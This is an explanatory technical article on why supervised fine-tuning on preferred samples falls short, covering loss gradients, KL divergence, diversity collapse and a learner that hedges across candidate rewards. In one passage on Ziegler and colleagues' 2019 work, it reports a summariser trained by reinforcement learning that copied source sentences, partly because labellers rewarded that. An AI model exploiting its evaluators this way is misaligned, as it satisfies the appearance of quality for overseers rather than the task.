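# Why fine-tuning only on preferred samples falls short, and what reward weighting changes

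## What it means to fine-tune on the preferred sample

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. A pre-trained model writes fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. It may answer a question or follow it with several more questions, since both are natural continuations (Goldberg, 2023). Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want.

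The simplest form of fine-tuning trains the model to make one target output per prompt, the *preferred sample*, more probable. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, and *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes it as one of the most widely used procedures for adapting a pre-trained model. Critics object that SFT trains on only one output when several may be acceptable, and that this output may itself be bad, because in many datasets it only had to be better than the alternatives.

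Both objections depend on what the training computes. Take the prompt "Write a short letter asking my landlord to repair the heating." For a prompt $x$, the model defines a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ for every possible output $y$. It builds this probability one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and the last token is a marker that ends the text:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

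The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which is easier to compute and to train on. If an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability is 0.18 and its log-probability is −0.693 − 0.916 − 0.105, or about −1.71. A more realistic letter of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 2 in ten billion, so even a letter made entirely of likely tokens is very unlikely.

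Write $y_w$ for the preferred sample, $D$ for the dataset and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. The SFT loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big].$$

For the three-token output, the loss is 1.71. If training raises the middle token's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.02. The sum usually includes only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training. Some versions divide the sum by the number of tokens, as McGill University (2026) does in lecture slides that call SFT "imitation learning". In the plain sum, a 200-token letter contributes twice as many terms as a 100-token letter, and averaging removes that difference.

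### Where the preferred sample comes from

Preferred samples come from three kinds of source, and the quality that one can infer from the label differs a good deal between them.

A *demonstration* is an output that an expert wrote or supplied, with no alternative to compare it to. Ouyang and colleagues started with human-written demonstrations when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, and then used human feedback on the model's own outputs. Someone who writes a letter as a demonstration implicitly vouches that it is good enough to send, but doesn't claim that it is the best letter or the only good one. The writer can also be careless or wrong.

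A *comparison winner* is an output that a judge chose over one or more others. Developers like such data because choosing an output is easier than writing one. Lambert gives this as a core reason for collecting it in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on learning from human feedback, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) makes the same case for having people pick the best response from a group. The judge claims only that the winner is better than the other outputs shown, which is much less than the writer of a demonstration vouches for. Lambert warns that the winner is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that the answers in a comparison may all be right or all be wrong. Some interfaces ask how strongly the judge prefers the winner, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce this rating to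 a better-or-worse label before training.

In *best of n*, the developer draws $n$ outputs from the model for each prompt, scores them all and fine-tunes on the highest-scoring one with the ordinary SFT loss. Lambert recommends 10 to 30 or more samples per prompt and gives a toy example with five prompts and four samples each. The procedure keeps a sample that scores 0.6 for the fifth prompt because it is the best of the four, but discards a sample that scores 0.7 for the third prompt because another scores 0.9. Keeping the five highest-scoring samples overall would retain the 0.7 sample, but it would leave the fifth prompt without a target and skew the data towards easy prompts.

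We can draw a firmer conclusion about a sample that met a fixed standard than about one that only ranked above others. For *Aryabhata* (2025), a language model for India's JEE mathematics examination, the developers sampled four worked solutions per question and kept only those whose final answer matched the known one. They kept about 350,000 solutions to around 100,000 questions, often several per question. Each solution ends in the right answer, though it may contain a faulty step. Questions on which all four samples failed provided no training target, whereas ranking the samples would still have produced one.

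The SFT loss reflects none of these differences. It contains $y_w$ but no term for how $y_w$ was chosen, so it treats an expert's letter the same way as the least bad of four poor letters.

### Reward, reference model and KL divergence

The usual way to put quality back into training is a *reward* $r(x, y)$, one number for a whole output to a given prompt. A person, a learned model or an automatic check can supply it. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, observe that rewards are straightforward for some tasks: a classifier can score sentiment, and a program can test code. Summaries and dialogue are harder, since their quality mixes coherence, faithfulness and brevity, and there developers tend to collect comparisons and fit a *reward model* to them. With a reward in hand, one can train the model to maximise

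$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big].$$

The important difference from SFT is in the subscript, where the outputs come from the model itself rather than from the dataset. Maximising this quantity by trial and error is called reinforcement learning (RL).

The *reference model* is the model as it stood before the current stage of training. Developers draw samples from it, or penalise the new model for moving away from it, and they usually measure the distance with the *KL divergence*:

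$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose only two letters to the landlord are possible, a formal one and a friendly one. The reference model gives each probability 0.5, and the new model gives the formal letter 0.9 and the friendly letter 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref}) = 0.9 \log \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37,$$

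$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{ref} \,\|\, \text{new}) = 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51.$$

So the order of the two models matters, especially when the new model never writes the friendly letter. In that case, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{ref})$ rises only to about 0.69, but $\mathrm{KL}(\text{ref} \,\|\, \text{new})$ becomes infinite because the reference model still produces a letter that the new model gives zero probability.

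Fine-tuning uses both orders of the KL divergence. The common penalty in reinforcement learning is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, with the new model first and a constant $\beta$ that sets the penalty's strength. SFT puts the data first. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) writes the SFT loss as a cross-entropy between the distribution of the targets and the model. This cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the targets to the model plus a term that training cannot change, so lowering the SFT loss lowers that divergence by the same amount.

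Training is *on-policy* when the samples for each update come from the current model ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained). A file of demonstrations stays fixed as the model changes. Best-of-n samples start out on-policy, but once fine-tuning has changed the model, they are samples from an older version of it. According to Le Roux and colleagues, strictly on-policy training is rare in practice, partly because large systems generate samples in parallel with the updates. Lambert describes a looser usage for preference data, in which samples from the same family of models count as on-policy.

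### Why developers use this loss

Fine-tuning on preferred samples is easy to implement and quickly teaches a model expert-like behaviour, as Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They add that it is the only workable option when a dataset has good examples but no bad ones, and there is no reward model. Reinforcement learning needs far more computing, as well as careful tuning and a reward. Amini and colleagues point out that this reward is often a second network, usually as large as the language model itself.

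Fine-tuning only on preferred samples is also stable, because a log-probability cannot exceed zero, which limits how far training can raise the log-probability of the targets. Lowering the log-probability of bad samples from a fixed dataset has no such limit, because the logarithm falls without bound as the probability approaches zero. Le Roux and colleagues argue that without safeguards this eventually ruins the model, and that deleting the bad samples prevents this but also discards whatever the model could have learned from them. They treat ordinary SFT as the special case in which the data are fixed and every sample has reward +1. Reward-weighted objectives replace that uniform +1 with a weight computed from each sample's reward.

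Wu and colleagues dispute that SFT is stable. They rewrite its gradient as a reinforcement-learning gradient in which an output earns reward only if it matches the target exactly, and that reward is multiplied by $1/\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. This factor is huge when the model gives the target a low probability, and they blame it for unstable updates. The algebra is right, but "unstable" is probably too strong. A target with probability 0.001 would appear in about one in a thousand of the model's own samples, and the factor of 1,000 exactly cancels that rarity. SFT therefore gives every target's log-probability gradient the same weight, however improbable the target was under the model. That can still be harmful, for instance when the target is a fluke or a mistake.

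### The two objections in plain words

Suppose the dataset's letter to the landlord begins "I am writing to report that the radiators in my flat have stopped working." The model would have written "The heating in my flat is broken. Could you send someone this week?", which would do just as well. The loss depends only on the probability of the dataset's letter, so it would reach zero only if the model wrote that letter every time. Goldberg describes perhaps the most intuitive argument against supervised training as the concern that it will "punish" the model for slight deviations from the prescribed text, and may require a phrasing that is hard to learn when the model already has an equally valid one. He does not find this argument very convincing, since supervised training seems to work very well in practice.

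The objection about bad targets concerns pairs in which both samples are poor. Suppose the model writes two letters for a tenant. One threatens to withhold the rent, which the tenant never suggested, and the other invents a date on which the boiler failed. A labeller picks the second letter as the less bad of the two. SFT then makes the invented date more probable, just as it would if a careful tenant had written the letter. Amini and colleagues, drawing on 2020 work on summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues, argue more generally that maximum likelihood does not separate major errors from minor ones, so a fabricated fact can count for no more than a badly chosen synonym. They add that the model learns to give probability to every target in the data, including the poor ones.

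Both objections can apply to the same prompt. Many letters would satisfy the tenant, but the labeller may have seen none of them.

### An early alternative to imitating the winner

The idea of learning from people's choices without copying the chosen text is older than ChatGPT. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks: continuing passages of fiction in a cheerful style, continuing them with vivid physical description, summarising Reddit posts and summarising news articles. For each prompt, the model produced four samples and a labeller picked the best. The researchers reasoned that offering four samples made better use of the time a labeller spent reading the prompt. They had also tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one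 another, and their scores drifted as the model changed.

They then fitted a reward model to the choices. It gives each sample a score, and training makes the labeller's actual pick $y_b$ as probable as possible under the rule

$$P(\text{pick } y_b) = \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}.$$

If the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the rule gives the top sample a 48% chance of being picked. Scores of 6, 5, 5 and 5 give the same chance, because only score differences within a prompt matter. A reward model trained this way therefore shares some of a comparison's limits in measuring absolute quality. But it uses the three losing samples, and it can score text that no labeller has seen.

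Finally, they trained the language model by reinforcement learning on this score minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty kept the output readable and within the range where the reward model was reliable. Without it, the cheerful continuations became strings of repeated words. With only 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the result to the original model's text for 88% of the passages in the cheerful task and 86% in the descriptive one. Adding comparisons of fresh samples from the model in training to those of the original model's samples made no difference for these tasks, but for summaries, the model trained with the fresh comparisons was preferred about two thirds of the time.

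On summaries, training on 60,000 labels produced a model that labellers preferred to a supervised one for 97% of Reddit posts and 80% of news articles. This is weaker evidence against imitation than it looks, because the supervised model learned from demonstrations, the datasets' reference summaries, and Ziegler and colleagues report no model fine-tuned directly on the labellers' picks. The labellers also preferred the new model's summaries to the human-written references, by 96% to 4% on Reddit posts, which the researchers found worrying. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copying kept its summaries accurate, and it probably also appealed to labellers who checked for copying because that was quick.

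The choices were noisy. Ziegler and colleagues write that a labeller often had to choose between samples "each of which has some deficiencies", trading accuracy against coverage or grammar. Two labellers picked the same Reddit summary out of four only 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. A dataset of only the preferred samples would have kept one summary from each comparison as the target and omitted both the disagreement and the three summaries that lost.

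## How the loss treats acceptable answers that were not the target

The SFT loss contains no term for an acceptable answer that was not the target. Training still lowers that answer's probability, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one and any increase for the target must come from other outputs. The gradient determines how much comes from acceptable answers and how much from bad ones.

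### Where the target's extra probability comes from

At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a *logit*, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Write $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $y$ for the target token. Then

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}, \qquad \ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_u e^{z_u}.$$

Now differentiate the loss $\ell$ with respect to each logit. The term $-z_y$ contributes −1 for the target and nothing for any other token. The second term contributes $e^{z_v}/\sum_u e^{z_u}$, which is just $p_v$, for every token. So

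$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad \text{for } v \neq y.$$

Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient, so the target's logit rises and every other logit falls in proportion to the probability the model currently gives that token. *SRFT* (2025), which combines SFT with reinforcement learning, derives the same result and concludes that SFT makes coarse changes across the whole vocabulary.

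This is awkward for acceptable alternatives, because in a good model they are often the most likely tokens other than the target. Suppose only three tokens are possible. A and B are acceptable, and W is wrong.

| Token | Probability | Gradient if A is always the target | Average gradient if A and B are targets equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (acceptable) | 0.45 | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| B (acceptable) | 0.45 | +0.45 | −0.05 |
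| W (wrong) | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

With A as the target, one step lowers the logit of B, the other acceptable answer, 4.5 times as much as that of W, the wrong answer. At a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 0.67 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.08 for W, so B loses 45% of its probability and W loses 22%.

A user who wants one good answer is still slightly better off, because the chance of getting A or B has risen from 90% to 92%. What the step reduced is the variety among acceptable answers. (The example also exaggerates. Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that all prompts share rather than the logits of one prompt.)

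### When varied data remove the problem

If half the targets are A and half are B, the average gradient is $p_v - q_v$ (last column of the table), where $q_v$ is the share of targets that are token $v$. Each example with target A still lowers B's logit, but with enough varied data, the examples with target B more than offset this. On average, a step of size 1 raises both acceptable logits by 0.05 and lowers W's by 0.10. The average gradient is zero only when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data, with A and B at 0.5 each.

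*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this with experiments on the probability that two independently drawn answers to the same prompt match. In the three-token example, this probability is 0.415 before training, compared with 0.5 for the balanced data and 1 for a model that always writes A. In all the experiments, more data from the target distribution moved the model's probability towards the target's. This is expected in theory because the square root of the KL divergence from the targets to the model bounds the gap between the two probabilities, and SFT lowers that divergence.

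The balance can also arise when each prompt has only one target. If thousands of tenants ask for similar letters, and half the targets are formal and half are friendly, the updates roughly average out across prompts.

The updates that lower the probability of other acceptable answers stop averaging out if the model memorises its targets. With one target per prompt, the loss on the dataset is lowest when every target has probability one, and several epochs (passes through the same data) bring a large model closer to that point. Long outputs also have far more acceptable versions than a dataset can cover. A letter with 30 places where either of two wordings would do has about a billion acceptable versions, and the dataset contains one of them. The model doesn't need to train on every combination, because it can learn each choice of wording from other letters. But a model with limited capacity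 may be unable to match the right mixture for every prompt, and maximum likelihood can then fail even though every demonstration is correct.

### Why a synonym can cost as much as a false fact

The same formula explains the complaint that maximum likelihood does not separate major errors from minor ones. The loss at a position depends only on the target token's probability, and the push on any other token depends only on that token's own probability, regardless of how close its meaning is to the target's.

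Suppose the target is a letter to a landlord that reads "The heating has been broken since Monday." The model gives "broken" and "out" a probability of 0.5 each, and later gives "Monday" and "Tuesday" 0.5 each. Each position adds 0.69 to the loss, and training pushes "out" down as hard as "Tuesday". The landlord would not care whether the letter said "broken" or "out", but "Tuesday" misstates when the heating failed.

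*LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from real training data. In one maths solution, the model divided its probability equally between "of" and "by" after "multiply both sides", and either would have led to a correct sentence. In another, it assigned 0.25 to each of four tokens: a plus sign and a minus sign, each with and without a space before it. The target was a plus sign, and SFT pushes the other three tokens down equally, even though changing the spacing leaves the mathematics unchanged and a minus sign would normally make the equation wrong.

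*SED-SFT* (2026) argues that diversity is unnecessary at some tokens and that preserving it there may reduce accuracy, so preserving every alternative would also be a mistake.

Translation is a good place to look for this problem because a sentence usually has many valid translations and the training data supply one. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) had professional linguists score five systems' translations of 200 sentences in each of two language directions. About 25% of the translation pairs tied for Chinese to English and 10% for English to German. The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter translation model on the best of up to six machine translations per sentence, as ranked by an automatic metric. For translation out of English, the overlap of character sequences with the reference rose from 52.25 to 53.29, but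 COMET, a learned score of translation quality, barely changed, from 84.32 to 84.26. The model apparently got closer to the reference's wording without translating better. An objective that also used the worst translation reached a COMET score of 85.05. This fits the objection, but the gain could also come from having a bad translation to learn from.

### Goldberg's doubt and his other arguments

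The averaging above is one reason to think Goldberg was at least partly right to doubt the argument about equally valid phrasings. In his 2023 essay, he gives more weight to two other arguments.

Demonstrations provide no negative feedback. In learning theory, a careless or hostile demonstrator can lead a learner to the wrong rule by withholding important examples. A learner that proposes its own answers and is told truthfully which are wrong can't be misled in this way. In the three-token example, SFT lowers the probability of W only as a side effect of raising the probability of A, and nothing in the data marks W as wrong.

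The argument Goldberg considers central comes from a talk by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and concerns questions the model must answer from its own knowledge. According to a report by The Decoder, Schulman gave the example of asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, where the target answer is "Solo". If the model learned this fact in pre-training, fine-tuning teaches it to answer from what it learned. If it did not, the same correct target teaches it to guess. The people who write the targets usually don't know which case applies. Schulman proposes including targets that express uncertainty, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to express it.

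One reader objected in the comments under the essay that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, the supervised models hallucinated less than the base models and the models trained further by reinforcement learning. Another replied that those figures pool models of different sizes, and that the supervised model's advantage over reinforcement learning held only at 175 billion parameters and was smaller than its deficits on other measures, such as following explicit constraints. A third doubted that the argument applies when fine-tuning updates all the weights, since the model could then learn the missing fact. Goldberg writes that his central argument "provably holds", which looks too strong given these comments. The mechanism is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how often the targets go beyond what the model knows.

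His practical proposal would also help with synonyms. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the human-written one. This check would accept a reworded letter but reject one with the wrong date.

### What researchers have measured

Board games allow a clean test of training on one target, because a program can list every optimal move. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on tic-tac-toe and three variants of it. Some datasets paired each board position with one optimal move, and others paired it with all of its optimal moves. Both kinds had the same positions and the same number of rows, so a position with three optimal moves filled three rows in each, with one move repeated three times in the first kind and three different moves in the second. They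 then drew eight moves from the model for each of 200 positions per game, half of which were not in the training data, and measured the entropy of its choices, which is zero when the model always plays the same move and rises as the choices spread out.

Some loss of entropy is unavoidable, because a player that avoids bad moves has fewer moves left. Sha and colleagues therefore worked out the highest entropy possible at a given accuracy. For a position with $n$ legal moves, $k$ of them optimal, and a probability $p$ of playing an optimal one, the ceiling in bits is

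$$H^{\max} = h_2(p) + p \log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2(n-k),$$

where $h_2(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The formula also fits the three-token example. Before the step, the entropy is 1.37 bits, exactly at the ceiling. Afterwards it is 1.17 bits, while the ceiling at the new accuracy is 1.32. So about three quarters of the entropy lost was more than the gain in accuracy required.

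The trained models also lost more variety than necessary. Entropy fell rapidly in the first few epochs, often long before accuracy was high. When trained on one move per position, models that wrote out their reasoning before moving ended up with almost no variety on the training positions. Training on all optimal moves kept entropy closer to the ceiling throughout, although models without written reasoning were often less accurate when trained this way. Having one target per position doesn't explain all of the narrowing, because written reasoning came with lower entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons, including those with the model before any fine-tuning. The experiment is also small, with simple games and one main model.

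In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions paired with demonstrations. They measured how much several answers to the same prompt share words and phrases, on a scale from 0 to 100. For OLMo-2-13B, this overlap rose from 12.3 to 24.5 on story continuations and from 13.9 to 45.0 on short prompts. Quality, which another language model scored out of 5, rose from 3.7 to 4.8 on stories and from 3.8 to 4.3 on short prompts. Overlap also rose for all the other models, except Qwen-3-8B on stories. Some of this increase is probably desirable, since a pre-trained model's answers vary partly because some are off-task. But when OLMo was fine-tuned with a modified loss that gives more weight to under-predicted tokens and discourages overconfidence, its overlap on stories was only 11.9 and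 its quality was 4.6, so most of the narrowing there was not necessary for better answers.

The choice of data also matters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open Olmo 3 models through their training stages and compared the meanings of 16 answers per prompt. SFT on reasoning examples from two teacher models left 62% less diversity than in the base model, averaged over 15 tasks. The model trained on data from many sources was only 38% below the base, even though its training started from the model that had already lost 62%. Both figures include lost diversity among incorrect answers. Among correct outputs alone, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following benchmark but only 38% on a programming one.

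Their results also complicate the worry about paraphrases. On creative writing, the finished reasoning model used more varied wording than the base model (0.80 against 0.23 on their measure), but its stories varied less in meaning (0.20 against 0.54). Later preference and reward training also contributed to these figures.

Wang and colleagues tracked non-target tokens that the base model had given a probability of at least 0.05. Standard SFT pushed 3.7% to 13.3% of them below 0.001. Their results only partly support their view that this causes a loss of correct solutions. After Qwen3-14B was fine-tuned on a mixture of datasets, its pass rate on a mathematics benchmark (the probability that one output is correct) fell from 69.5% to 51.6%, but its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell only from 89.4% to 85.8%. If losing alternatives were the main damage, one would expect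 the second figure to fall more. With their remedy, which keeps the relative probabilities of the alternatives close to the base model's, the figures were 64.2% and 89.2%. On the mathematics tests for Llama-3.1-8B, though, standard SFT did better than the remedy.

More correct targets per prompt seem to help models generalise. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-7B on one correct solution to each of about 15,000 maths problems. They then used about 39,000 correct solutions, often several to a problem, and performance on reasoning tasks outside mathematics rose almost to that of a model trained by reinforcement learning. Larger datasets also covered more of the rarer solution methods. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers improved the results further, perhaps because many of their intermediate steps were sound,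 so variety among correct answers can't be the whole explanation.

When the training data has only one answer to a prompt, a developer can generate more. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a procedure that writes successive variants of the original answer and checks that each keeps the original meaning. Because of that check, the procedure can add new wordings but not a different solution.

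The loss on a single target is lowest at probability one, so SFT may also make models overconfident. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that after SFT, scores based on the model's token probabilities did tend towards overconfidence, but scores based on agreement between repeated samples tended towards underconfidence. The paper also tested how well confidence scores rank outputs by quality, across three tasks, six models and twelve kinds of score. After SFT, the ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations and better in 104. Of the statistically significant changes, 47 were improvements and 43 were deteriorations.

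## When maximum likelihood fails although every demonstration is correct

In the three-token example, varied data removed the problem because the model could match the mixture of targets. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study a setting where such a match isn't guaranteed. An expert gives one correct answer to each training question, and any correct answer earns full marks at test time. They prove that maximum likelihood, the principle behind the SFT loss, can fail in this setting no matter how many demonstrations it has, and that a different learner succeeds with the same data.

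### Two ways to make the problem learnable

Let $\tilde\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the demonstrator answers question $x$ with $y$. The learner sees $m$ question-answer pairs. A reward $r_\star(x, y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the learner never observes it. The value $V(\pi)$ of a policy is its average reward on new questions, which here is its accuracy. The learner should find a policy $\hat\pi$ with $V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\tilde\pi) - \varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$, but $\hat\pi$ doesn't have to match the demonstrator's distribution over answers.

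Learning to answer unseen questions correctly requires some assumption, since otherwise their correct answers could be anything. The usual assumption is that the demonstrator $\tilde\pi$ belongs to a known, limited class $\Pi$ of policies. Joshi and colleagues instead assume that the reward $r_\star$, which determines correctness, belongs to a known, limited class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate rewards, and they let the demonstrator choose among the correct answers in any way.

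Maximum likelihood works under the assumption about the demonstrator. Foster, Block and Misra analysed this in 2024 under the name of behaviour cloning, which means imitating an expert by fitting the expert's actions. As Joshi and colleagues restate the result for a demonstrator who is always correct, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V(\tilde\pi) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; D_H^2(\tilde\pi, \hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}.$$

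The middle term is the squared Hellinger distance, which sums $(\sqrt{p} - \sqrt{q})^2$ over all outcomes, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the learner assign to an outcome. The right-hand inequality is the standard result that a distribution fitted by maximum likelihood approaches the true one with enough data. The left-hand inequality holds because the demonstrator never gives a wrong answer, so each wrong answer has $p = 0$ and adds $q$ to the distance. The learner's error rate is the sum of these $q$ values, so it cannot exceed the distance. With 1,000 candidate demonstrators, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 6%. For a demonstrator who sometimes errs, the bound can weaken to the square root of this, about 25%.

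$\Pi$ has to describe the demonstrator's habits as well as their knowledge. Suppose each question has three correct answers, and consider only demonstrators who choose evenly among some of them. Three answers have seven non-empty subsets, so $q$ questions allow $7^q$ different demonstrators, all of whom agree about what is correct. The logarithm of $7^q$ is about $1.95q$, so the bound drops below 100% only when there are about 12 demonstrations per possible question. Joshi and colleagues compare this to modelling how particular students write up their solutions to maths problems when one only needs to know what makes a solution correct.

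Converting a policy class into a reward class, by comparison, doesn't make it larger. Each policy in $\Pi$ defines a reward that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give, so there are at most $|\Pi|$ rewards. If the demonstrator is always correct, a learner that does well on the reward defined by the demonstrator's policy also does well on the true reward. For such demonstrators, assuming a small reward class is therefore weaker than assuming a small policy class.

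Answering correctly can be much easier than matching the demonstrator's distribution. In the extreme case where every answer to every question is correct, the learner gets full marks with no data. But if there are twice as many questions as demonstrations, at least half the questions never appear in the data, so the learner can't know how the demonstrator would have answered them and can't match the demonstrator's distribution.

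### Data that cannot exclude a wrong standard

Maximum likelihood requires a class of policies to fit. When only $\mathcal{R}$ is known, a natural choice is every policy whose answers are all correct under at least one candidate reward in $\mathcal{R}$.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rewards, "only 0 is correct" and "both are correct". In fact only 0 is correct, so every demonstration shows 0. The demonstrations are consistent with both rewards, so they can't rule out the second. A policy maximises the likelihood if it always answers 0 to the questions in the data. Answers to other questions don't affect the likelihood, so a policy that answers 1 to all of them has the same likelihood as one that always answers 0. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally common questions, at most 1% of the questions appear in the data, so the policy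 that answers 1 to the rest is right at most 1% of the time.

The theorem shows only that *some* maximiser of the likelihood fails. The policy that always answers 0 is also a maximiser and is never wrong. A neural network trained on a thousand zeros would almost certainly answer 0 to the next question too, because it uses the same weights for all questions. That tendency comes from the network and its training, not from the likelihood. On harder tasks, the network and its training may or may not favour correct answers.

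### When more data favour the wrong answer set

Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can still fail even if we allow only one policy per candidate reward, the one that chooses with equal probability among all the answers that reward accepts. This restriction makes the policy class as small as the reward class and removes the tie between policies in the example above.

Suppose there is a single question with 20 possible answers. Eleven are correct under the true reward, and ten are correct under a rival reward. Only one answer is correct under both, and the demonstrator always gives that one.

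| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 11 | 10 |
| Probability its policy gives the demonstrated answer | 1/11 | 1/10 |
| Likelihood of $m$ demonstrations | $(1/11)^m$ | $(1/10)^m$ |
| True accuracy of its policy | 100% | 10% |

Maximum likelihood picks the rival because the rival spreads its probability over fewer answers, and the chosen policy is right one time in ten. More data only strengthen the evidence for the wrong choice. After 100 demonstrations, the rival's likelihood is nearly 14,000 times as high. With sets of 101 and 100 answers, accuracy would be 1%.

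Here maximum likelihood fails even without a tie, because neither policy matches a demonstrator who always gives the same answer. If the demonstrator had chosen evenly among the 11 correct answers, each demonstration would have had a 10 in 11 chance of ruling out the rival. If the class had included the policy "always give the demonstrated answer", maximum likelihood would have chosen it and been right every time. An SFT model can easily represent that policy, so the example shows what happens when a class is too narrow for its data, and I would hesitate to read it as a prediction about ordinary fine-tuning. A loss based on the total probability of all correct answers would not penalise the larger set, but the learner isn't given the answers in that set.

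Even when maximum likelihood fails this way, with enough data the fitted policy gives at least one correct answer a probability of $1/\kappa$ or more on nearly all questions, where $\kappa$ is the largest number of answers that any candidate reward accepts for a question. In the example, this guarantees 10% instead of zero. Long texts have so many acceptable versions that $1/\kappa$ is close to zero, so the guarantee is useless for them.

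### A learner that hedges across candidate rewards

The successful learner goes through the data one question at a time. It answers each question and then sees the demonstrator's answer, but is never told whether its own answer was right. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026), which uses the same technique for a related problem, remarks that it seems surprising that a learner can limit its mistakes without such feedback.

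A majority-vote learner gives the answer that the most remaining candidate rewards accept, then drops every candidate that rejects the demonstration. If all remaining candidates accept a common answer, the learner gives such an answer and is right. Otherwise, the demonstration eliminates at least one candidate. The learner therefore makes at most $|\mathcal{R}| - 1$ mistakes, but for some classes of a million candidates it makes at least 499,999.

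Joshi and colleagues improve on the vote by giving each candidate a weight, which starts at 1. For each question:

1. The learner adds up, for every possible answer, the weights of the candidates that accept it, and gives the answer with the largest total.
2. It sees the demonstration and sets the weight of every candidate that rejects it to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer. All other weights stay the same.

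This solves both examples on which maximum likelihood failed. In one, both candidates accept the answer 0, and in the other, the true and rival rewards both accept the shared answer, so the learner gives these answers from the start.

An example with four candidates and three questions shows what the doubling adds. Candidate $r_4$ is the true one, and each question has two possible answers, A and B. Candidates $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ accept A on every question. Candidates $r_2$, $r_3$ and $r_4$ accept B on the first question, only $r_3$ and $r_4$ accept it on the second, and only $r_4$ accepts it on the third. The demonstrator always answers B, and the learner breaks ties in favour of A.

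| Question | Weight for A | Weight for B | Learner's answer | Weights of $r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | A (wrong) | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | B (right) | 0, 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | B (right) | 0, 0, 0, 2 |

The majority vote would have tied on all three questions and got them all wrong. The doubled weight of $r_4$ breaks the later ties.

To prove that there can be at most $\log_2 |\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, let $a$ be the total weight, before an update, of the candidates that accept only the learner's answer, $b$ the weight of those that accept only the demonstration, $c$ the weight of those that accept both and $d$ the weight of those that accept neither. The learner chose the answer with the most weight, so $a + c \ge b + c$, and so $a \ge b$. The update removes $a$ and $d$ and doubles $b$. The total weight changes by $b - a - d$, which is never positive,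 so the total never exceeds its starting value of $|\mathcal{R}|$.

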